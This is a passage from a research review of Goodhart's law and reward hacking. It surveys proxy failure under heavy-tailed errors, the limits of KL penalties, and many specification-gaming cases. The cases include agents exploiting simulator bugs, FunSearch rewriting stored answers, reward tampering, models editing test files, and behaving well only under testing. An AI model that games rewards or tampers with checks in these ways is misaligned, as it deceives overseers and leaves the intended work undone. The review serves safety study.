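In *metric manipulation*, the agent sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher alters grades. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) describes a small simulation in which a dog in Scotland decides whether to wear a coat for its walk. High air pressure usually brings sunshine, and a barometer in the house usually shows the pressure correctly. The dog can go out, wait a turn, or press a button that forces the barometer to read high. It receives a reward of 8 for going without a coat in sunshine, 4 for wearing one in rain, and −8 for either mistake. Waiting or pressing the button gives a reward of −1.

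In the first experiment, the pressure was random each turn. A genuine high reading makes sunshine 82% likely, so leaving without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After a button press, sunshine is 50% likely and leaving without a coat earns nothing on average, so the dog should wait for a genuine reading.

Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each with the pressure hidden. A2C, which learns only from the policy it is currently following, learned to wait every time and averaged 4.15. DQN, which also learns from a store of past experience, learned to press the button every time and averaged 2.05. When the pressure was visible, neither algorithm pressed the button. Ashton suspects that DQN's store mixed high readings that reflected the real pressure with high readings forced by the button, because it didn't record which action came before each reading.

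The reward in this experiment was correct, since it depended on the weather. The DQN dog treated a sign of good weather as a cause of it, and so lost reward. If the designers had instead rewarded high readings, pressing the button would have been a good policy for any algorithm, and the same manipulation would have been reward hacking.

### Is a trained policy an adversary?

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of one kind, related to a principle in social science called Campbell's law, uses two proxies:

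regulator's proxy = regulator's goal + X

agent's proxy = agent's goal × X

X is the error in the regulator's proxy. Suppose the regulator is a developer who picks the highest-scoring answers from a pool supplied by someone who wants to advertise a product. For each answer, X is either 2 or −2, and the answer scores 1 on the supplier's goal if it promotes the product and −1 if it criticises it. The supplier keeps only the answers for which X and this score have the same sign. Half of the remaining answers promote the product and half criticise it, so the pool looks balanced. But the developer's scoring favours answers with X = 2, and all of those promote the product.

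The other kind is the cobra effect. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. In this model, the regulator's incentive changes the agent's goal:

agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's proxy

The agent then finds something that affects the proxy but that the regulator had treated as fixed, such as the number of captive cobras. A reinforcement learning agent fits this formula with its old goal set to zero, and the robot that throws a blanket over the clutter is doing the equivalent of farming cobras. On this reading, nearly every case of reward hacking is adversarial.

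Gao and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy. They didn't expect manipulation in their experiments because the models were too weak, and they warn that their results may stop holding for models capable of it. The choice of definition matters less during training, because if a designer repairs one weakness, the policy may learn to exploit another whether or not it plans to. It matters more at deployment, because a policy that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests, which blind trial and error would not produce.

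*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the adversarial category is too broad. It adds that this category is about agents while the others are about statistics, which makes it hard to show that the four are distinct or cover every case. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already called this category less clear than the others. He also said that his later work treats every failure involving several agents as a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, the other three labels describe how a proxy fails, and "adversarial" describes why someone exploits it.

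### Why the tails of the error matter

How far designers can safely optimise a noisy proxy depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 8 standard deviations is about 50 billion times rarer than one of 4. Under a power law, doubling the size of a large error might make it only 8 times rarer, however large it already is. A distribution is called heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

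In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. For most of their results, they assume that the error is independent of the goal, so knowing how good an option is gives no information about the error in its score. They measure the correlation between proxy and goal within the top fraction of options by proxy score. Under the weak Goodhart's law, this correlation falls towards zero and further optimisation becomes useless. Under the strong law, it turns negative and further optimisation does harm.

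A power-law error can produce the strong law even when it is independent of the goal. Suppose the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the probability density of the error falls as 1/x⁵. Errors above a large value then exceed it by a third of that value on average. An option worth 0 scores at least 10 only if its error is at least 10, and the options worth 0 that reach this score average 13.3. For an option worth 1, an error of 9 is enough, and the options worth 1 that reach 10 average 13.0. Above a score of 10, worse options therefore tend to score slightly higher. As selection tightens further, the expected goal falls back to its average before selection, because a goal between 0 and 1 makes almost no difference to the score when the error is enormous.

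El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit for errors of this kind. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few proxies for human preferences could come close to.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the correlation falls to zero but the goal still rises towards its maximum, as in the earlier example with a standard normal goal and noise. They also redefine the weak case as one where the goal stays below its maximum, and the strong case as one where it falls to its minimum. The power-law example above is therefore strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one.

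| Goal | Error | Independent? | Effect of tighter selection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Yes | Goal levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Normal | Normal | Yes | Goal keeps rising; correlation falls very slowly to 0 | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Yes | Goal rises, then falls back to its average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than the goal's | Yes | Correlation approaches 1 | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
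| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail than the goal's | Yes | Correlation turns negative | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Normal | Normal, smaller variance than the goal's | No | Goal keeps rising; correlation falls to 0 | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Exponential | Power law, larger errors for worse options | No | Goal falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| No lower limit | Power law, thicker tail for worse options | No | Goal falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

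The last row is the most worrying. In that example, the error has an average of zero and the same variance for every value of the goal, so a designer who checked both would find nothing wrong. But extreme errors are more likely for worse options, and strong optimisation selects options with extreme errors.

Thinner-tailed errors are not always safer when the error and the goal are not independent. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's exponential example, the average goal before selection is 1. If errors are at least 1 and their density falls as 1/x³, keeping only scores above 100 reduces the expected goal to about 0.0001. If the density falls as 1/x⁴, a thinner tail, the expected goal is about 0.000001. Errors in this example are so closely tied to poor options that a large error is even stronger evidence of a poor option when the tail is thinner.

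El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between an algorithm and its users could create heavy-tailed errors. They simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen, and gave the designers a proxy that underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version had a true score of 56,539, but the version the proxy ranked highest had a true score of 986. They present this as a suggestive toy example and don't claim that real recommenders behave this way.

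### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers who train language models on a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, in the hope of staying where the reward model is accurate. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which compares the probability P(x) that the trained policy gives each output with the starting model's probability Q(x):

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

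Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty can fail when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. In that case, for any target, there are policies whose average proxy reward exceeds it and whose KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily small.

A policy can raise its average score with little KL divergence by very occasionally producing outputs with extremely high scores. Suppose the starting model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and a new policy raises that chance to 10/t but otherwise behaves the same. If t is 1,000, one output in a hundred now scores above 1,000, which adds at least about 10 to the average, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. If t is a million, the gain is still at least about 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003. With a light tail such as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases, because the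 starting model would be far less likely to produce such outputs.

If errors in the reward model cause the heavy tail and the true reward is light-tailed, the true reward of these policies approaches a value no higher than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policies in the proof are useless rather than destructive. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the true reward, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and that the failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence.

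If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. This reassuring result depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample without it, in which options are selected if their proxy score exceeds a threshold. The true reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. As the threshold rises, almost all selected options have a true reward in that range and a large error, so the expected true reward approaches a finite limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, although a direct calculation gives 1.

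A different penalty may help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Rényi divergence, which penalizes large ratios between P(x) and Q(x) more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example, the order-2 divergence is about 11.5 when t is 1,000 and 18.4 when t is a million, so the penalty grows as exploits become rarer and more extreme.

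Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on rewards raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, with their signs kept. This preserves the ranking of individual outputs but can reverse the ranking of policies. For example, a policy that always scores 1.5 has a higher average than one that scores 1 half the time and 1.9 otherwise, but raising the scores to the eighth power changes the averages to about 26 and 85, respectively. They used a stronger reward model, kept out of training, as a substitute for the true reward. The score from this model rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but was much more stable and usually levelled off with Rényi penalties. Their theorem doesn't cover power laws, and it limits how far the proxy can rise without guaranteeing that the true reward will improve.

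A simpler remedy is to cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent's capped reward would not reflect the full size of huge gains or losses, so the cap could itself misspecify the reward.

### Unknown tails and overlapping variants

This helps only if designers know something about the tails, and they rarely do. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal, while one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. Using their best find 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. This suggests light tails, but they could search only a tiny part of the possible text, and 16,000 answers are too few to learn much about one-in-a-billion events.

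Even a light-tailed error may not be reassuring. Gao and colleagues found that true scores fell with further training, which shouldn't happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error depends on the true reward. If they are right, most of the encouraging results assume an independence that doesn't hold in the systems designers care about.

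The variants also overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that they often occur together. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart. Length may improve answers up to a point, or it may only accompany the informativeness that improves them. A reward model could learn the same preference for length in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher could pad some short answers and ask people to rate them again. This overlap complicates later attempts to match the variants with particular specification problems.

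*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't really Goodhart's law, since an imperfect proxy can remain as good a guide at high scores as at low ones. In the standard normal example, each extra point of proxy reward always predicts another half point of the goal. The post dismisses the fall in correlation among top scorers as a technicality, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this fall a very weak Goodhart's law. For someone deciding whether to keep training, the post's position is stronger, because the goal is still improving.

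A 2025 forum post by Mateusz, presenting a colleague's ideas from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, instead treats every Goodhart problem as a mistake about a causal diagram, a map of which variables affect which. A *structure* error is a mistake about the variables or the arrows between them, a *function* error is about the size or shape of an effect, and a *randomness* error is about the probabilities of chance events. Each can arise because someone learned the wrong thing, conditions changed later, or the intervention itself changed what had been true, which gives nine combinations.

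Mateusz treats extremal Goodhart as a function error, causal Goodhart as a structure error, and adversarial Goodhart as a case of changed conditions. This separates the two readings of answer length, since the designer has the function wrong if length helps only up to a point and the structure wrong if it never helps. It also suggests what to investigate next. But it returns to classifying mistakes, and it has trouble with noise. Regressional Goodhart doesn't count as a randomness error, because chance events in the diagram can't depend on what the agent chooses, whereas selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Mateusz represents the noise as a direct arrow from the intervention to the measurement. That arrow looks the same whether the errors are normal or follow a power law, so a designer could draw the diagram correctly and still not know when to stop training.

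## The third view: sort failures by the part of the system that is exploited

Designers can use statistics to see that a proxy may fail, but once an agent has failed, an engineer needs to know what to repair. The argument for the third view is that the engineer should usually repair the part of the system that produced the undeserved reward. If the reward formula rewards the wrong behavior, the engineer should rewrite it. But if a bug in the simulator lets the agent skip the task, a better formula may not help.

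In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reviewed possible causes of such failures, using a collection of about 60 examples. They define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The specification includes the main reward, any extra rewards and the training environment, so exploiting a simulator bug counts. They don't consider gaming a fault in the learning algorithm, because a good algorithm ought to find unexpected ways to score. The same ability led DeepMind's AlphaGo to Move 37, which astonished Go experts during its match against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to separate such discoveries from gaming.

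*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, 16 of them newly documented accounts from the scientists involved. It divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories: cases where the reward itself is flawed, and cases where the reward may be reasonable but the agent escapes a constraint that the designers took for granted. Dividing these further helps with repairs, because the judge who applies a reward and the channel that reports it can also fail.

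### The reward formula

In one of DeepMind's examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Picking up the block and placing it is difficult, so the agent flipped it over, which left the bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the reward should also have required the red block to be the right way up and lined up with the top of the blue one.

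The best-known case is an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark used the game in an internal benchmark for racing and assumed that its score would reflect progress in the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle through three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

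Krakovna and colleagues classify the points for targets as a badly designed shaping reward, meaning an extra reward for steps along the way. One safe kind of shaping subtracts as many points for going backwards as it adds for going forwards. If moving from the third marker to the fourth adds 1 point, returning to the third subtracts 1 point, so a full circle adds nothing. The lagoon targets added points on every hit and never subtracted any, so circling kept raising the score.

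A similar failure occurred in StarCraft II, where Mikayel Samvelyan and his colleagues rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Units from the Protoss, one of the game's three factions, have shields that slowly recover. The agents learned to avoid killing these units, wait for the shields to recover, and damage the shields again.

Rewarding a boat for hitting targets is reasonable if each target can be hit only once, and rewarding damage is reasonable if damage is permanent. Dharna and colleagues therefore conclude that designers have to examine the reward together with the whole environment.

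### The evaluator

People, reward models and automatic checks can give the wrong answer even when the designers have asked the right question.

The claw that hovered between the camera and the ball exploited the human evaluators, who had trouble judging depth from a single camera angle. They were shown two short video clips at a time and asked which came closer to the goal. The question was the right one, so the researchers kept it and added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

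An automatic check failed in the dungeon game NetHack. Martin Klissarov and his colleagues trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The check recorded a success in 40% of attempts, which no earlier method had managed. The researchers found that the agent stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster's appearance changes at random each turn. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the check recorded a success because it identified characters by their appearance on the screen instead of by who they really were.

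Reward models are harder to repair because nobody wrote down the rule they follow. At OpenAI, Paul Christiano's team accidentally trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the language model steered every story towards a wedding party. Christiano suspected that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

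Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) measured such weaknesses directly in *HARVE*. They assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, one sound and one flawed, and tested eight openly available reward models on 967 of the pairs. Overall, the models preferred the sound answer 67.5% to 84.1% of the time, but some did much worse on particular flaws. One model chose the sound answer only 21% of the time when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats.

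Liu and colleagues repair the reward model by changing only its last step, which multiplies a list of internal features by a list of weights and adds up the results. Suppose the first feature tracks soundness with a weight of 3, and the second tracks missing caveats with a weight of 1. A sound answer with features (0.6, 0) scores 1.8, while a flawed answer with features (0.5, 0.6) scores 2.1. Setting the second weight to zero leaves the sound answer at 1.8 and lowers the flawed one to 1.5. In a real model these features are mixed together, so Liu and colleagues estimate the direction in which flawed answers differ from sound ones and remove the part of the weights that lies along that direction.

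The repairs raised the preference for sound answers by an average of 21.1 percentage points on the types of flaw they targeted, but sometimes lowered scores on other tests. The model that had ignored missing caveats saw its score on difficult mathematics questions in another benchmark drop from 36% to 29%. These tests also use fixed answers, whereas a policy in training would search for new ones that the repaired model still overrates.

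### The environment or simulator

Bowen Baker and his colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with walls, ramps and movable boxes. They rewarded the hiders for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, so the reward matched the aim of the game. In the first version, the playground had no edges. The hiders used their head start to grab a wall and kept running away, holding it between themselves and the seekers.

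The researchers enclosed the playground and penalised agents for leaving it. The agents then found bugs in the simulator's physics. Seekers climbed onto boxes and "surfed" them over to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at just the right angle to force them through the wall, where the seekers couldn't use them.

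In early experiments without the extra rewards for damage, the StarCraft agents also learned to leave their environment by running outside the area where the learning system controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent AI then took over and fought the battle. The score rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight until they watched the games. They fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary.

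A physical machine can have the same weakness as a simulator. Researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an agent to control the magnetic coils that hold plasma in place inside a fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it successfully.

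Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to real deployments because the underlying problem is a false assumption. The designers of a traffic system, for example, might assume that the routing software has no security holes, probably without thinking about it. An agent that found a hole could exploit it just as the hiders exploited the missing edges.

### The channel that reports the reward

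The channel consists of the sensors, files and computer memory that carry information to the evaluator and scores to the agent, and any of them can fail. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

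They describe the problem with a corruption function C, which may act differently in each state s:

observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s)

In most states C changes nothing, but in the shower it turns every true reward into 1. This is worse than random noise, which averages out over enough visits to a state. The observed reward in the shower is always 1, so further visits make the robot more confident in the false reading.

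Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can reliably solve this problem without some assumption about how rewards become corrupted. Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1 per step, or bake cakes, where it observes 0.8. In one world, the shower reading is false, and the true rewards are 0 for showering and 0.8 for baking. In another, each of those true rewards r is replaced by 1 − r, so showering is worth 1 and baking 0.2. The robot observes the same numbers in both worlds, so it can't tell which one it is in.

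Over ten steps, always showering earns a true reward of 0 in the first world and 10 in the second. Always baking earns 8 and 2. Each of these policies falls 8 points short of the best result in one of the two worlds. Splitting the time equally earns 4 and 6, which is 4 points short in both. The theorem shows that if every combination of true reward and corruption is possible, every policy has a worst-case loss at least half as large as the worst policy's.

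The designers can help by guaranteeing that some states are uncorrupted, such as those inside the laboratory, and by limiting how many others can be corrupt. But Everitt and colleagues show that even under these assumptions, an agent that reasons carefully about possible corruption can still do almost as badly as possible. They suggest giving the agent richer data, so that it can learn a state's value without relying on a sensor that the state may corrupt, such as one that gets wet in the shower. They also suggest choosing at random among options that look good enough. If 100 states appear excellent and 2 of them are corrupt, a random choice picks a corrupt one only 2% of the time, whereas an agent that looks for the highest reading may choose a corrupt one directly.

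The 2017 theory treats the circling boat and the short-circuited sensor as the same problem. This makes sense from the learner's side, because in both cases the agent receives a high reward for something worthless. It is much less useful to an engineer, because the two failures need different fixes. The boat's score counter correctly reported points for targets, so the fault was in the reward formula. Changing the formula would not have helped with the robot in the shower, because its sensor reports the maximum whatever the formula is.

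Reward tampering occurs when an agent gains reward by changing how the system computes or reports it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent that edits the file containing the scoring rule tampers with the function, and a cleaning robot that covers its camera tampers with the inputs. Correcting the reward function makes unwanted behaviour less rewarding, but an agent that can rewrite the function can also undo the correction. The paper examines when an agent would have an incentive to tamper as a means to more reward, and sets out design principles that together remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

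Dharna and colleagues describe a real case from program search, not reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind's FunSearch uses a language model to write programs and keeps those that score well. In some runs, researchers compared a program's output with a correct answer stored in memory. FunSearch wrote code that found the stored answer and changed it to something easier to match. The scoring rule was right, and the obvious fix is to keep the answer where the program can't reach it.

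People's preferences can also be part of the channel. Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users. It could earn high reward by giving good directions or by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Engineers can't prevent the nudging by moving users' preferences to a protected part of memory.

### Four levels of exploitation

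*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by researchers at Fudan University, applies the same idea to language models and sorts the exploited parts of the system into four levels.

| Level | What the policy exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that usually accompany good answers | Padding an answer to make it longer |
| Representation | Checks that see only the result | Guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning |
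| Evaluator | Weaknesses of a reward model or AI judge | Wording an answer to trigger the judge's approval |
| Environment | Tools, tests, logs and sensors | Rewriting a software test so that it always passes |

The survey explains all four with what it calls the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People care about many qualities of an answer, which the survey groups together as z. An evaluator reduces them to a single score:

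e = C(z)

C here stands for compression, not corruption. Suppose the designers want a program that passes its tests, works on other inputs and is easy to read. If the evaluator checks only the tests, a good program and one that just lists the expected answers both score 1. The survey calls this loss of information "objective compression", and it is the first force in the hypothesis. The second is optimisation amplification, in which training pushes the policy towards whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. Listing the answers may be much easier than writing a good program. The third is co-adaptation, in which the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other during training and may come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

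The hypothesis explains well why similar failures appear whether the score comes from people, AI judges or automatic tests. But compression is harmful only when the lost information would have changed the ranking. The result of a game of Go reduces hundreds of moves to a win or a loss and is still an excellent reward for a system that is supposed to win. Compression also explains tampering poorly, because even a perfectly detailed evaluator would not protect against an agent that can change the score after the evaluator has calculated it.

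The levels also don't all correspond to parts of the system. A padded answer exploits a weakness in the reward model, so it could belong to the feature level or the evaluator level. The survey separates the two levels partly by whether the policy has begun to treat the evaluator as something to manipulate, and an engineer can't tell this from the padded answer alone.

### Language models in the old gridworlds

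In 2017, Jan Leike and his colleagues published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles that test whether agents behave safely. Some have two scores, an observed reward that the agent receives and a hidden one that measures what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the grids into text and gave them to language models. The prompts showed the grid and the possible actions but did not explain the goal, the rewards or what counted as safe.

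Three of the puzzles correspond fairly closely to different parts of the system. In Boat Race, a flawed formula rewards the agent for crossing arrows, although the designers want complete laps. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The table lists the observed reward, then the hidden reward, both averaged over 100 runs of up to 50 steps.

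| Model | Boat Race | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 / −14.0 | 14.8 / 0.4 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 / 12.7 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 / −9.1 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 / 48.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 7.8 / 3.8 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret these results as specification gaming without any training on the task. That interpretation is too strong for some puzzles. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one arrow, but it earned less observed reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, so it did poorly even on the proxy. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, which suggests that they didn't understand the penalty. Good scores could also be accidental. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking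 did well because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for something to collect.

Part of the failure occurred because the prompts did not state the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which was still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without that instruction.

Their training experiments are better evidence of reward hacking. They trained four smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four did badly on both the observed and hidden rewards. After training, the 7-billion and 14-billion models earned an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race, and a hidden reward near 0, by stepping back and forth over an arrow. That is almost as much observed reward as Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by completing laps as intended, so the observed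 reward barely distinguishes the two behaviors.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to the models' initial competence. A model that can already read the grid finds the nearest reward immediately, and training reinforces that behavior before the model has tried a full lap. They tried giving credit to individual steps, showing the model more of its own history, and telling it to explore. None of these removed the failures, although the instruction to explore delayed one of them. A mild bonus for varied outputs had no effect on the exploits, and a stronger one made the outputs incoherent.

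### Does capability move exploitation up the levels?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* claims that as policies become more capable, they progress from exploiting surface features to exploiting the environment itself. The NetHack agent offers some support, since earlier algorithms had played the same task without discovering the hallucination, and Klissarov and his colleagues suspect that their agent found it because it explored more deeply. Similarly, an agent can't rewrite a software test until it can find and edit the file.

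Other cases don't fit this order. The claw had not learned to grasp, so it deceived its judges by exploiting the camera angle, which the survey places at the highest level. The StarCraft agents escaped their environment by walking out of it, which was much easier than learning to fight. In Tomato Watering, GPT-4.1-mini had a larger gap between observed and hidden reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which did far better in Boat Race. An untrained model may have used the bucket by chance, but the exploit still didn't require much skill.

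More capable models may still exploit the lower levels. The survey cites evidence that larger language models are more sycophantic, meaning they agree with users even when the users are wrong, and it lists sycophancy as a feature-level exploit.

Greater skill can even make an exploit less rewarding than playing properly. OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play Minecraft, first on videos of human players and then by reinforcement learning. The agent found that clicking on an item in the recipe book and quickly closing the inventory made the item appear without being crafted. The reward function counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it to make anything else. A version with extra practice on the early part of the game didn't adopt this exploit. Dharna and colleagues suggest that once an agent can craft properly, real items lead to larger later rewards than fake ones.

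What an agent can access explains these cases better than its capability alone. The claw could move in front of the camera, and the StarCraft units could cross the boundary. A chatbot that can only write text has no test file to change, even if it is much more capable. Capability matters because it lets an agent use rare or complicated exploits, but these may be in any part of the system.

A proper test would give models of increasing capability access to all four levels and record which they exploited. Çağatan and Zhao kept the puzzles fixed and increased the model's size, but each puzzle has only one main loophole, so larger models could not switch to exploiting another level. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, compared with about 25 and 10 for two of the three runs of the next largest, so the gap stayed at about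 15. Budget limits also ended the largest model's training on this puzzle and Boat Race before it had fully settled.

### One exploit, several possible repairs

Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary between a flawed reward and an escaped constraint is "necessarily fuzzy", and their own cases show that a failure's category can depend on how researchers repaired it. They list the hiders who ran away forever under escaped constraints, but say that the case could easily have gone under flawed rewards, since the researchers repaired it with both walls and a penalty. If Samvelyan and his colleagues had penalised the StarCraft agents for leaving the controlled area instead of changing the boundary, Dharna and colleagues would have classified that failure as a flawed reward, even though the agents' behaviour would have been the same.

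This weakens the original argument for the third view. If engineers classify a failure by the repair they chose, they can't use the classification to choose the repair. There can be several options, as there were for an agent trained on Pokémon Red. Peter Whidden rewarded it for seeing screens unlike any it had seen before, to encourage exploration. It stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. He studied the place where it was stuck and raised the amount of change needed to earn a reward, after which it explored the rest of the map. He could also have removed the animations, or given the agent a description of the scene instead of the raw image.

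The list of places is still useful for comparing repairs. Whidden only had to change one number to adjust the threshold, whereas removing the animations would have meant altering the game. Some repairs also generalise better than others. A penalty for leaving the StarCraft battlefield has to outweigh whatever an agent can gain by leaving, while a boundary that never hands over control works at any level of reward. The place matters even more for tampering, because the agent may undo a repair made in a part of the system it can alter.

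A more basic limitation is that anecdotes show what can happen but not how often. Dharna and colleagues looked for surprising behaviour, and DeepMind's collection contains only examples of gaming. Neither counts the training runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't provide the rates that controlled studies of current agents try to measure. The number of stories about each part of the system is also a poor guide to where exploits are most common, because some exploits are harder to notice and less fun to retell. People are more likely to report a burning boat going in circles than a reward model that slightly overrates confident answers. Exploits can be missed even during training, as when the StarCraft researchers thought their training was going well until they watched the games.

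## The fourth view: sort failures by what the trained system learns

The fourth view holds that the disposition a system learns matters more than the exploit itself. Fixing a loophole doesn't undo what an agent learned by exploiting it. This matters little for an agent that plays only one game, because its designers can fix the game and retrain the agent. But a language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks. If training rewarded it for cheating on one coding test, closing that loophole may leave a model that tends to exploit other loopholes.

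Suppose a coding model has learned to stop the test program before any test can fail. It could have learned a habit tied to that program, in which case it will write ordinary code everywhere else. It could have learned a general strategy of satisfying whatever evaluates its work, so that it copies expected answers in one task and flatters a human judge in another. Or it could have learned to misbehave more widely, so that it also deceives users or helps with harmful requests when nobody is scoring it. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. A designer can deal with a habit by fixing one test, but a general strategy could affect every evaluation of the model, and wider misbehaviour may appear where there is no evaluator.

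### What a reward reinforces

The same training step could produce all three outcomes. A common method for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose that in eight attempts at a hard problem, seven fail without hacking and receive a reward of 0, while one hacks the reward and receives 1. The average is 0.125, so the hack is 0.875 above average and each failure is 0.125 below. Training then makes the hack more likely and the failures less likely.

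Training reinforces a reward hack by adjusting the weights that produced it, and those weights also affect other behaviour. The hack may have come from a memory of how the test program works, from reasoning about what the checker looks at, or from a readiness to ignore what the user wanted. The reward is the same in each case, so training can strengthen any of them.

By the same arithmetic, a model's starting tendencies matter. If it hacks in 1% of attempts, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain a hack that training can reinforce. If it hacks in 0.01% of attempts, only about 0.08% do. Once the model hacks in all eight attempts at a task, their rewards all equal the average and it stops learning from that task.

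### A few bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studied how small a starting tendency can be. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, one answer is 2 × 3 + 7. The model can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test, so it could change the target to 12 and answer 2 + 3 + 7, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes. The true reward, which the researchers kept out of training, depends on whether the answer solves the original puzzle.

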